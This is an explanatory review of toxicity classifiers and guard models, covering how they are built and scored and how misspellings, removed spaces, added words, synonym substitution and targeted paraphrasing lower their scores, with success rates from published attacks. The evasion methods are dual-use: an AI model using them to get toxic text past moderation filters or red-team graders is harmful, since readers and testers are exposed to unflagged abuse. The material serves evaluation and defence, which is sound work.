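# Toxicity classifiers under rewording and style change, and what their weaknesses mean for automated red-teaming

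## What do toxicity classifiers measure, and how is text generated against them?

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely readers are to find a text toxic, offensive or hateful. Websites use these classifiers to hold back comments or queue them for a human moderator. Developers of language models use them to clean training data and to check what a finished model writes. These checks include automated red-teaming, in which a program writes thousands of test prompts meant to draw harmful replies from a language model, and a classifier scores the replies. In both moderation and red-teaming, someone may be producing text to get a particular score from the classifier, and such text exposes mistakes that ordinary comments rarely would.

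### Toxicity, offensive language and hate speech

Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has a widely used definition of toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition is based on the effect on readers, so a comment can be toxic without swearing or targeting a group.

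Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. Much offensive language falls outside this definition, such as crude banter between friends or a quoted rude song lyric. Hate speech can also be polite. "Left-handed people are, regrettably, unfit to hold office" contains no rude word but still attacks a group. *Beyond Hate* (2026) separates incivility, which concerns tone, from intolerance, which concerns content.

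Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish hate speech from merely offensive language. They collected tweets containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon and had at least three crowd workers label each one. Of 24,802 labelled tweets, the majority of coders called only 5% hate speech and 76% merely offensive. The classifier did well overall, but when it labelled a tweet as hate speech it was right only 44% of the time, and it found 61% of the tweets that the coders had called hate speech.

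Datasets define toxicity differently because their makers have different purposes. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five points on which definitions of hate speech vary: which groups count as targets, whether a group's dominance matters, who is speaking, what kind of negative reference the text makes to the group, and what consequences it may have. Broader schemes also cover language that doesn't target a group. The MuTox guidelines, reproduced in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), count profanity and pornographic language as toxic, but not a news report's description of violence. A text that seems to fool a classifier may therefore fall outside the definition used to label its training data, so anyone counting successful attacks has to say whose definition applies.

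Different written definitions sometimes produce nearly the same labels. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared six definitions, using one language model to apply each to 392 conversations. On hate speech, the resulting labels and the human labels differed from one another in only 3 to 20 cases per thousand. But the conversations came from a benchmark with no hate-speech category, so they may have included few hard cases. People rating actual comments disagree a lot. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85% of comments, including over whether they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform.

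### From human ratings to a score

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe in unusual detail how they built a classifier. They asked crowd workers whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. Only 0.9% of a random sample did, too few to learn much from, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, 16.9% of which contained attacks or harassment. At least ten people judged each of the 115,737 comments. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, a typical value for this kind of task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

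Suppose seven of ten raters call a comment an attack. The label can be the majority verdict, 1, or the fraction, 0.7. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its predictions close to the labels by minimising the cross-entropy $H(y,\hat{y})=-\sum_i y_i\log\hat{y}_i$, where $y$ is the label's distribution over "attack" and "not an attack" and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted one. Wulczyn and colleagues got better results by training on fractions, even when the task was to predict the majority verdict.

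The choice also determines what the score means. A model trained on fractions predicts the share of raters who would object, while a model trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most of them would. Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, describes the first kind of score, saying that 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight people in ten would find it toxic. Neither kind measures severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that most readers miss.

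The operator picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. A higher threshold flags less harmless text but misses more toxic text. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, where the two kinds of error were equally numerous. Because any single threshold can distort a comparison between models, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) prefer AUC in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. By that measure, the Wikipedia classifier did better than the pooled judgments of three crowd workers. But it was tested on comments that people had written for each other, with no classifier in mind.

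### Four kinds of classifier

Scoring services such as Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint run on their owners' servers. A user sends text and receives scores for a fixed list of attributes. Perspective's list includes insult, threat and identity attack. Much of the research in this field used Perspective, which closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

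Fine-tuned encoders are models that anyone can download. They usually start from BERT or RoBERTa, neural networks that have already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. A developer adds a small output layer and trains the whole model on labelled comments. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, most of them BERT or RoBERTa models, on 7,838 texts. Language models had written the texts, and three of the researchers had labelled them by hand. The best detector, a RoBERTa model called TweetHate, caught 81% of the hateful texts, and 89% of the texts it flagged were hateful.

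A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard because moderation tools applied one fixed policy and did not distinguish a user's request from an assistant's answer. Llama Guard's input has four parts: written guidelines for each category of harm, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) built HaloGuard 2.0, which instead produces a probability at every step of a reply and can cut the reply off midway. While building it, they found that a guard trained in the ordinary way had mostly learned to judge the prompt. When they gave that guard the same prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer, it labelled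 both correctly in 13.9% of pairs.

An LLM judge is a general language model, with no special training for the task, that receives a policy, a text and a request for a verdict. The judges in *Jagged Judges* (2026) answer "toxic" or "not toxic" under one template and give a rating from 1 to 5 under another. A yes-or-no judge may have no numerical threshold to adjust, so the wording of its instructions determines how strict it is. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) got markedly different error rates from GPT-4o-mini by changing only its grading prompt.

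### Words, characters and subwords

All of these models first split text into units, and the choice of unit determines which spelling changes can cause errors. The simplest unit is the whole word. Davidson and colleagues' classifier used counts of single words and of two- and three-word sequences. Such a model has no weight for a word that never occurred in training, even if its meaning is obvious to a person.

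A classifier that uses short character sequences is less affected by misspellings than one that uses whole words. The three-character sequences in "rubbish" are "rub", "ubb", "bbi", "bis" and "ish", and a misspelling that changes only the last letter keeps four of the five. Wulczyn and colleagues found that character sequences outperformed word sequences across their models, and they suspected that tolerance of odd spelling was the reason.

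BERT and most later language models split text into subword tokens, using a fixed vocabulary that holds common words whole and builds rare ones from fragments. A familiar insult may be a single token that appeared thousands of times in toxic training comments, but changing one letter can split it into fragments that lack that association with toxicity. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) identifies misspellings, emojis and deliberate obfuscation as weak points of rigid vocabularies. Its replacement model processes raw bytes, the numbers in which a computer stores characters, and learns to group neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four. This model had the better average score across twelve languages, although a subword model specialised for online comments scored slightly higher on ordinary English (0.982 against 0.977).

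### Counting the errors

Take an invented batch of 1,000 comments, of which human readers find 100 toxic.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic to readers | 70 | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless to readers | 70 (false positives) | 830 | 900 |

A false negative is toxic text that the classifier passes, and a false positive is harmless text that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, here 70 out of 140, or 50%. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, here 70 out of 100. Overall accuracy is 90%, but a classifier that flagged nothing would also be 90% accurate.

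False positives often come from single words. Lenin and colleagues list "shoot" (to photograph) and "coke" (the drink) as examples. In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues found in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that Perspective scored "It's stupid and wrong" at 89% and "It's not stupid and wrong" at 83%.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that count as successful, but the literature uses the term for two different quantities. For Shen and colleagues, it is the fraction of rewritten hate speech that a detector misclassifies as harmless. If someone rewrites the 70 toxic comments caught in the table and 42 of the new versions pass, the rate is 60%. If readers no longer find 12 of those 42 toxic, only 30 are real successes, and the rate falls to 43%. For Zhou and colleagues, it is the share of harmful requests with which a tested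 model complies, and in practice a classifier or judge does the counting. If the table instead described 1,000 replies from a tested model, the reported rate would be 14% and the true rate 10%. Half of the reported successes would be harmless, and 30 harmful replies would be missing from the results.

Wulczyn and colleagues set a threshold at which false positives and false negatives balanced, so their classifier estimated the overall frequency of attacks well, even though 37% of the comments it flagged were not attacks. That threshold works for a statistic about Wikipedia but is less suitable for a red team that hands individual replies to developers as faults to fix.

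### The classifier as target and as grader

When the classifier is a target, the generator writes the text that the classifier scores. Hosseini and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model's workings but can submit phrases and see the results. Such an attacker changes a toxic phrase, keeps the changes that lower its score, and repeats this until the phrase passes. Numerical scores make this much easier than pass/fail verdicts would, because they show progress long before the text crosses the threshold.

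The attacker has a toxic text $x$ and wants a version $x'$ whose score $s(x')$ is below the threshold $t$ but that readers find as toxic as before. The second condition is called label preservation, and no formula captures it. Shen and colleagues' formal statement instead limits the size of the change. This is a rough substitute, because a tiny edit such as inserting "not" can turn an insult into its denial, and a paraphrase can keep the insult while replacing every word.

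When the classifier is a grader, the generator writes a prompt $p$, the tested model writes a reply $y$, and the generator's reward rises with $s(y)$. Human judgment doesn't affect the reward, so a harmless reply earns as much as a harmful one with the same score, and a harmful reply that scores low earns little or no reward.

| | False negative: toxic text passes | False positive: harmless text draws a flag |
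|---|---|---|
| **Target classifier** | The generator has what it wants: toxic text reaches readers. | The generator gains nothing. Innocent users lose their posts, which limits how strict the operator can afford to be. |
| **Grader** | Real harm stays hidden from the tester. The generator earns no reward for it and may stop looking there. | The generator earns a reward for finding nothing, and the tested model looks worse than it is. |

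The same classifier is often used for both moderation and red-teaming. garak, a tool for testing language models, can use Perspective as its detector, with a score of 1.0 counting as a hit, and Shen and colleagues note that OpenAI used its moderation endpoint to measure the toxicity of GPT-4 before release. Research on evading moderation is therefore relevant to red-teaming, but mainly for what it shows about false negatives, because attackers look for toxic text that the target classifier misses.

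A grader can miss many harmful texts and flag many harmless ones. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a recall of 52.5% for Llama Guard 4 on harmful replies across five benchmarks, meaning it missed nearly half of them. WildGuard, another guard model, reached 72.3%. Shen and colleagues found that Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of the harmless texts by GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those by GPT-4, which swore far more often in harmless contexts. A red team using Perspective to grade those GPT-4 texts would have recorded more than half of the harmless ones as hateful, even though nobody had searched for texts that would fool it.

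## How do misspellings, spacing and added words change a toxicity score?

Misspelling a word, moving a space or adding a few harmless words can lower a classifier's score without changing the message.

### Why small edits work

A word-based model has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every word outside it with one shared placeholder, the unknown token. A misspelling such as "idoit" therefore removes the insult from the model's input. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that swaps two letters near the middle of a word. It leaves the first and last letters in place because psychologists have found that these matter most to readers. The swap does less damage to a character-based model.

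Word-based models use spaces to find where words begin and end, so a space inside "idiot" produces two unknown tokens. If the writer deletes every space, the comment becomes one unknown token, and the score depends on whatever the model associates with that token. A character-based model loses only the character sequences that contained a space.

Adding neutral words can lower a toxicity score even though the insult stays intact and correctly spelt. Suppose that a simple classifier gives each word a weight $w_i$, computes the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i$, and flags any comment above 0.3. If "idiot" has weight 2 and the other words have weight 0, "You are an idiot" averages 0.5. With twelve neutral words after it, the average falls to 2/16, or 0.125, and the comment is not flagged. Real classifiers are more complicated, but Gröndahl and colleagues argue that they have the same flaw, because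 their output depends on how much of a text looks hateful. A human reader needs only one hateful sentence to judge a text hateful, however much friendly material surrounds it.

### Nine phrases on Perspective

In February 2017 Hosseini and colleagues hand-edited nine sample phrases from Perspective's demonstration website. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, or put full stops or spaces inside the offensive words. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the edited ones between 2% and 20%. Swapping two letters in "stupid" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%.

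Perspective was fairly robust to random changes, so an attacker had to try several misspellings to find one that worked. But an edit that worked on a word in one phrase usually worked on it in others, so an attacker could build up a dictionary of successful edits. The test covered nine hand-edited phrases, which is enough to prove that such edits exist but not to estimate how often they succeed.

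### Seven models and six edits

In a much larger test, Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven classifiers from four earlier papers, applied six automatic edits to the hateful texts in each test set, and measured F1 on the hate class. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and it falls to 0 when a classifier catches no hateful text. In the table, scores in brackets are for models retrained with edited copies of their training texts. CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural networks that process a text as a sequence of words.

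| Edit | Character-based regression, Wikipedia | Character-based neural network, Wikipedia | CNN+GRU, Davidson's tweets in two classes | CNN+GRU, racist and sexist tweets | CNN+GRU, tweets about refugees and Muslims | LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | Word-based regression, Davidson's tweets in three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
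| Letters swapped | 0.60 (0.71) | 0.55 (0.71) | 0.31 (0.35) | 0.27 (0.67) | 0.23 (0.61) | 0.40 (0.66) | 0.30 (0.42) |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 (0.74) | 0.59 (0.73) | 0.00 (0.33) | 0.09 (0.77) | 0.03 (0.76) | 0.19 (0.71) | 0.04 (0.48) |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 (0.71) | 0.75 (0.71) | 0.04 (0.34) | 0.43 (0.66) | 0.08 (0.63) | 0.42 (0.64) | 0.18 (0.44) |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 (0.75) | 0.56 (0.76) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.02) |
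| Common words added | 0.48 (0.68) | 0.50 (0.72) | 0.04 (0.38) | 0.64 (0.75) | 0.18 (0.70) | 0.27 (0.68) | 0.48 (0.44) |
| "Non-hate" words added | 0.47 (0.67) | 0.48 (0.67) | 0.01 (0.27) | 0.50 (0.74) | 0.14 (0.64) | 0.15 (0.69) | 0.45 (0.30) |

Removing spaces reduced the score of every word-based model to about zero, while character-based models kept more than half of theirs. Character features did not protect the models in this way against added words. The program appended 10 to 50 random words, taken either from the thousand most common words in a large collection of books or from the harmless class of the training data. Knowing the training data helped an attacker only a little on most models.

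Davidson and colleagues' three-class classifier was the only model that added words barely affected. Its resistance came from the make-up of its training data: most of the non-hateful tweets were offensive, and ordinary words don't make a text look like an offensive tweet. Added words severely worsened the performance of the CNN+GRU model, which was trained on the same tweets in two classes.

The researchers then both removed all the spaces and appended the word "love". The scores of all five word-based models fell to between 0.00 and 0.01, and those of the two character-based models fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. "Love" was the only word the word-based models could recognise, and it indicated the harmless class.

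Gröndahl and colleagues didn't ask readers to rate the edited texts. They concede that a comment without spaces is noticeably harder to read, but argue that someone determined to insult a person would accept that. This is plausible for a short insult but less so for a long paragraph. A human moderator would immediately spot missing spaces or fifty random words.

### What retraining repaired

Retraining on edited copies worked best when the edits were predictable. The program always replaced a given letter with the same digit, so the copies included nearly every altered form the model would later encounter, and one CNN+GRU model recovered from 0.09 to 0.77. Swapped letters and inserted spaces can disguise a long word in many ways, and models recovered well but not fully from those edits.

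Retraining did not help the word-based models with removed spaces, because each run-together comment becomes a new "word" that is useful only if someone posts exactly the same comment again. The character-based models recovered fully. Most models improved a lot on added words, but Davidson's classifier got worse, falling from 0.45 to 0.30 on the "non-hate" words. These results show that the value of retraining on such attacks depends on the edit and on how the model splits text.

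When Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted the nine edited phrases from 2017 to Perspective, seven scored 0.64 or more and the other two scored 0.38 and 0.53, so the model had evidently been updated. The researchers then removed the spaces and added "love", and all nine scored below 0.40, Perspective's limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". "It's stupid and wrong" scored 0.17 with the old edit in 2017, 0.82 with the same edit a year later, and 0.35 with the new edit.

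Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, also found that the 2017 edits no longer worked, and they tried others on a dataset of 20,705 tweets. They counted an edit as successful if the tweet no longer scored above 0.66. Swapping letters in the most toxic words succeeded for 31% of tweets, replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets for 57%, and removing all spaces for 80%. Their best result, 86.8%, came from combining look-alike letters with underscores in place of spaces. That figure includes tweets for which Perspective returned no score, and without them it is 79.8%. Whether an unscored comment evades moderation depends on whether the website publishes it or holds it for a moderator.

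Those percentages probably overstate real evasion. A fall from 0.67 to 0.65 counts as a success, and the only check on meaning was a class presentation where fellow students agreed that the displayed examples were still hateful. Kahu and Ahuja posted the results in 2025, but the work is older. It was a class project that cites nothing later than 2019.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change or letting users select an earlier version. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts for language models, in which the newer version of Perspective labelled 49% fewer of the same prompts toxic. An evasion rate measured on Perspective therefore describes the service at the time of the test, and nobody will be able to repeat the measurement after Perspective closes.

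### Noise made without access to the classifier

Hosseini's attacker could see the score after every edit, but most people who post comments can at best find out whether a post stayed up. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested what such a person could do with public data alone. They trained a simple word-counting model on 1.8 million labelled comments and took the 50,000 words it associated most strongly with toxicity. A program then disguised those words wherever they occurred by scrambling their inner letters, substituting look-alike characters, or replacing them with similarly spelt words. It also copied harmless stretches of the comment to the end as distractors.

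The program never queried the classifiers under test, but it cut a BERT classifier's recall from 0.91 to 0.60 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.72 to 0.34 on tweets. Nearly all the loss came from the disguised words, which alone cut BERT's recall on the Wikipedia comments by 33%, while the distractors alone cut it by 4%. Gröndahl's added words did far more harm, but he used older models and added unrelated vocabulary, whereas Kurita and colleagues only repeated text already in the comment.

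Kurita and colleagues also used readers' ratings to check whether the edited comments kept their labels. Ten people gave 800 ratings to 200 comments, each seeing either the original or the edited version of a comment. The original got the higher toxicity rating in 14% of cases, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference. This is better evidence than the earlier studies offer, but half of the comments were harmless to begin with. If the 14% all fell among the 100 toxic comments, readers found 28 of those milder after editing, and the classifier would have been right to rate some of the apparent evasions as non-toxic.

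Most people also wouldn't bother to disguise every suspicious word. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) limited the edit to one word per post. They asked three people to imagine trying to get 100 hateful tweets past a filter and to mark the words they would disguise. Disguising a word from the resulting list lowered F1 by 13% on average, across twelve kinds of edit and a range of classifiers. People evidently know which word will get a post flagged, since their choices lowered F1 as much as words chosen by inspecting a trained model (13%) and more than random words (3%). Disguising every longer word lowered it by only 16%.

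Real-world misspellings seem to degrade Perspective's performance less than deliberate attacks do. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, a 2022 study of such misspellings, Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when misspellings replaced a quarter of a sentence, and to 0.82 when they replaced half.

### Harmless sentences with high scores

The same reliance on individual words produces false positives. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a common curse word to friendly sentences, Perspective's score for "You are great" rose from 0.03 to 0.82, and its score for "Food is amazing" rose from 0.02 to 0.68. Most of their two-class hate-speech models likewise labelled the majority of offensive but non-hateful tweets as hate. One CNN+GRU model labelled 89% of these tweets as non-hateful, but apparently because over 40% of the words in an average sentence were unknown to it and it associated the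 unknown token with harmless text.

A more recent audit, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025), found this pattern in AutoMod, a filter in use on the streaming site Twitch. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent test messages through private Twitch channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. When the researchers added slurs to messages that had passed, it blocked all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage.

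Negation shows the problem most clearly. Hosseini and colleagues inserted "not" into their nine phrases, and the scores fell by only 6 to 15 points. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, putting "not" before the words that contributed most to each comment's score. Perspective recognised about 0.3% of the 800 resulting comments as harmless. The study appeared in February 2026 but seems to date from around 2022, so it is weak evidence about Perspective's final version.

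Their remedy is a program that wraps around the classifier. It uses a grammatical parser to split a sentence into negated and other segments, scores each separately, and replaces the score $s$ of a negated toxic segment with $1-s$. The final score is the average of the segment scores, weighted by word count. With this wrapper, 82% of the negated comments in one test set and 87% in the other passed as harmless.

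These figures overstate how well the wrapper works, because every comment in the test had the same correct answer and a program that passed everything would have scored 100%. The assumption that "not" makes a comment harmless is also doubtful when other insults remain in it. Much of the drop in score comes from averaging, which in the worked example lowered a score of 0.8 to about 0.2 before the program reversed anything. Averaging would also lower the score of a real insult in a long comment with a harmless negated clause, so the wrapper may reduce false positives by adding false negatives.

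### Cleaning the text before scoring

Normalisation means converting a text to a standard form before the classifier scores it. Alternating capitals had almost no effect on the classifiers that Aggarwal and Zesch tested, because most of them first converted everything to lower case, the simplest kind of normalisation. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) adds a separate filter in front of Perspective to restore disguised words.

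Most edits have a matching repair. Kahu and Ahuja propose, but didn't test, mapping look-alike letters back to the Latin alphabet, deleting invisible characters, treating underscores as spaces, and using a dictionary to split run-together text. Gröndahl and colleagues tested two repairs. A spell-checker raised the LSTM from 0.40 to 0.67 on swapped letters, but raised one CNN+GRU model only from 0.23 to 0.43. For the character-based models, they deleted all spaces in both training and use, which made spacing edits ineffective and lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

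Repairs can also introduce errors. "Nowhere" may be one word or a run-together "now here", and a spell-checker may turn a rare name into an insult. Aggarwal and Zesch cite Richard Gaywood, who couldn't use his surname on a platform because it begins with "gay". Context can settle some of these cases. Kurita and colleagues trained a model to guess the original word from its neighbours, so that it could tell whether "duck" meant the bird or a disguised curse. Character edits reduced its recall by 28%, compared with 33% for BERT, but distractors hurt it more than they hurt BERT. Averaging the two models' predictions gave a recall of 0.73 on the combined attack, compared with about 0.60 for each model alone. Retraining both on edited text raised the averaged model's recall to 0.80.

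Another option is a model that depends less on spelling. Lees and colleagues replaced up to half of the letters in English comments with look-alike characters or strings. All the models they tested got worse, but their byte-based model did best at every level of disguise. After further training on disguised comments, its score fully recovered, while a subword model's stayed about two points of AUC below its original level. Jigsaw first launched the byte-based model only for ten newly supported languages, which didn't include English.

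Newer language models read misspelt text far better than a 2018 word-based classifier, but misspellings still cause errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that realistic typing errors lowered the accuracy of 18 open models on a range of tasks, and that larger models were not reliably less affected. In *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), about three ordinary typos per message lowered the share of malicious prompts that a detector caught by 12 percentage points. The detector used a language model's internal activity, and the typos left the model's own replies essentially unchanged.

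Correcting spelling doesn't help against added words, because they aren't misspelt. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest looking for hateful material anywhere in a text and ignoring the rest, as a keyword list does, but a keyword list would also flag friendly sentences that contain a curse word. Scoring each sentence separately and keeping the highest score would limit how much added words dilute the score, but would produce more false positives in long texts. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, so anything offensive after that point had no effect on the score. The published documentation did not mention this limit.

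## Do word substitution and paraphrase fool classifiers while the text stays toxic?

Developers can clean up misspellings and odd spacing before scoring because both are visible in the text, but replacing one ordinary word with another leaves no such trace. Substitution is more likely than misspelling to change the meaning, though. "Idoit" is still the same insult as "idiot", whereas a synonym may be milder or no insult at all, in which case a lower score may be correct.

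### Searching for the word to replace

Most substitution attacks need nothing from the classifier except its score. Let $x_{-i}$ be a text $x$ without its $i$-th word, $w_i$. The importance of that word is the fall in the toxicity score $s$ when the program removes it:

$$I(w_i)=s(x)-s(x_{-i})$$

The program ranks the words by importance and starts with the top one. For each word, it tries a list of replacements and keeps one that lowers the score. It stops when the text scores below the threshold or when it has changed as many words as its settings allow.

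In an invented example, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives "Our new manager is a fool" a score of 0.88. Removing "manager" lowers the score to 0.85, so that word has an importance of 0.03. Removing "fool" lowers it to 0.08, so "fool" has an importance of 0.80 and the word-substitution program replaces it first. "Idiot" raises the score to 0.93. "Muppet", a British insult that appears in the classifier's training data mainly as the word for a puppet, lowers it to 0.31, and the comment passes. "Dreamer" lowers it to 0.05, so a program that looks only for the lowest score will choose "dreamer", even though calling someone a dreamer is hardly an insult.

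Ranking the words of this sentence takes seven queries, one for the original and one for each word removed. A 60-word comment takes 61 queries before the program replaces a word.

Some attacks take replacement words from a thesaurus. Others use word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together, or a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts words to fill a gap. A word that fits the gap may not be a synonym. For example, "genius" can fit where "fool" did. Attacks therefore add constraints, such as requiring the same part of speech or a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old and new sentences.

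### Success rates without readers

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, used this search in ToxicTrap, a set of attacks on toxicity classifiers. Their recommended version tries replacing each important word with its 20 nearest neighbours in an embedding designed to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. It also tries misspellings and look-alike letters.

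ToxicTrap can attack multilabel classifiers, which may label the same comment as obscene, insulting and threatening. Removing only one label would still leave the comment flagged. The search therefore maximises a combined score, and an attack succeeds only when the "benign" label scores above 0.5 and every toxic label scores below 0.5.

ToxicTrap fooled a multilabel model trained on Wikipedia comments on 98.75% of the toxic comments it had originally caught, using about 49 queries each. On a simple toxic-or-benign model, the rate was 99.27%. It was only 72% on a model trained on the Davidson tweet dataset, probably because most of those tweets are offensive and the model rarely labels a tweet benign. A search that develops several partly altered versions of each tweet in parallel raised this rate to 90%, but needed 442 queries per tweet instead of 48.

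These figures include the misspellings. With synonyms alone, the three rates were 96%, 97% and 67%. Limiting the search to the five nearest neighbours reduced them to 84%, 86% and 34%. Much of the success therefore came from more distant neighbours, which are usually less similar in meaning.

Bespalov and colleagues measured how often the attacks succeeded, how many queries they used and what share of words they changed, but not whether readers still found the texts toxic. Some of their own examples clearly were no longer toxic. The masked language model replaced an insult with "child" in one and with "wolf" in another, and the classifier correctly labelled both results non-toxic.

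An attacker who has a copy of the model can also use its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the error. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers this way and succeeded on 32.6% to 69.1% of texts. They also report that the attacks cut every model's accuracy to nearly zero, but they apparently measured accuracy only on texts where the attack had succeeded, so a result near zero was almost guaranteed.

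Most of their successes on Wikipedia comments were harmless comments that the model flagged after the change, rather than toxic ones that it missed. The test set contained 583 toxic comments and 6,817 harmless ones, and the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 4,443 of those successes involved harmless comments. In one printed example, the model called a complaint about the American immigration system toxic after "USA" was changed to "us".

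### Replacements that people already use

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, argue that ordinary synonyms suit this task badly because they tend to be less offensive than the words they replace. They looked instead for words that people had used to evade classifiers. They collected 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that existing classifiers flagged. That left 8.5 million, many of which had probably been deleted because a user or moderator objected. They then trained a word embedding further on these tweets. The first replacement that evaded Perspective was, on average, the offensive word's 11th-nearest neighbour in the ordinary embedding and its third-nearest in the new one.

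Their attacker runs the search against a surrogate classifier and sends only the finished tweet to the target. In one test set, the attack reduced the share of offensive tweets that Perspective caught from 68% to an average of 41%. In a second set, with more clear-cut cases, the share fell from 97% to 54%. The special embedding was no better than the ordinary one at lowering Perspective's accuracy, though it helped against one of the two BERT classifiers.

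Three crowd workers then compared each of 50 altered tweets with its original. By majority vote, 62% kept their meaning, 34% kept part of it and 4% lost it. How to count the middle group is unclear. In one of those tweets, "threat" had become "approach" and "dumb" had become "rude", which makes part of the sentence nonsense but leaves it insulting. A tweet can also keep nearly all its meaning but lose the one word that made it offensive, so these votes don't show whether the original label still applies.

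### Rewriting the whole sentence

A paraphrase can change word order, grammar and vocabulary at once. In an untargeted attack, a language model rewrites the text without any information about the classifier, and the attacker submits versions until one passes. In a targeted attack, the attacker trains the paraphraser using the rewrites that the classifier gets wrong.

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, built a targeted paraphraser called TPRL. They first trained a language model, FLAN-T5, on about 77,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces rewrites, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned most. The reward for rewriting $x$ as $\hat{x}$ is

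$$r=0.5\,\bigl(1-p(y\mid\hat{x})\bigr)+0.5\,MI(x,\hat{x})$$

Here $p(y\mid\hat{x})$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the original label $y$. $MI$ is mutual implication, the average of another model's estimates of whether each sentence implies the other. Kassem and Saad chose it because "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" have very similar embeddings. A further penalty keeps the paraphraser from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour and producing gibberish.

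The weights give the same score, 0.5, to a faithful paraphrase that the classifier still catches with certainty and to a rewrite that passes with certainty but shares no meaning with the original. Kassem and Saad partly address this problem by discarding every finished text with a mutual implication score below 0.5. But mutual implication doesn't measure tone. "He is a fool" and "He has poor judgment" come close to implying each other, and most people would find the second much less rude.

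Five classifiers correctly labelled between 35% and 42% of the paraphrases from TPRL's trained paraphraser, compared with 63% to 90% of those from the untrained one. The two ranges may not cover the same tasks, however, because the untrained paraphraser's versions of hate speech and offensive tweets failed the meaning filter. TPRL produced an average of only 135 usable texts for the hate-speech dataset, compared with 3,825 for news articles. Three annotators judged that 72% of TPRL's rewrites kept their label, but they saw only 36 texts, all film reviews.

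An attack that learns from a classifier's outputs needs many queries, and a website would probably block an account that submitted hundreds of near-identical posts. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) limits its method, TREPAT, to 50 queries per text. TREPAT splits a text into fragments and has a language model rephrase each one. It then breaks the rephrasing into separate edits, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and applies them one after another, keeping the five best versions at each step. The most successful rephrasing instructions mostly asked for a more formal or informal style.

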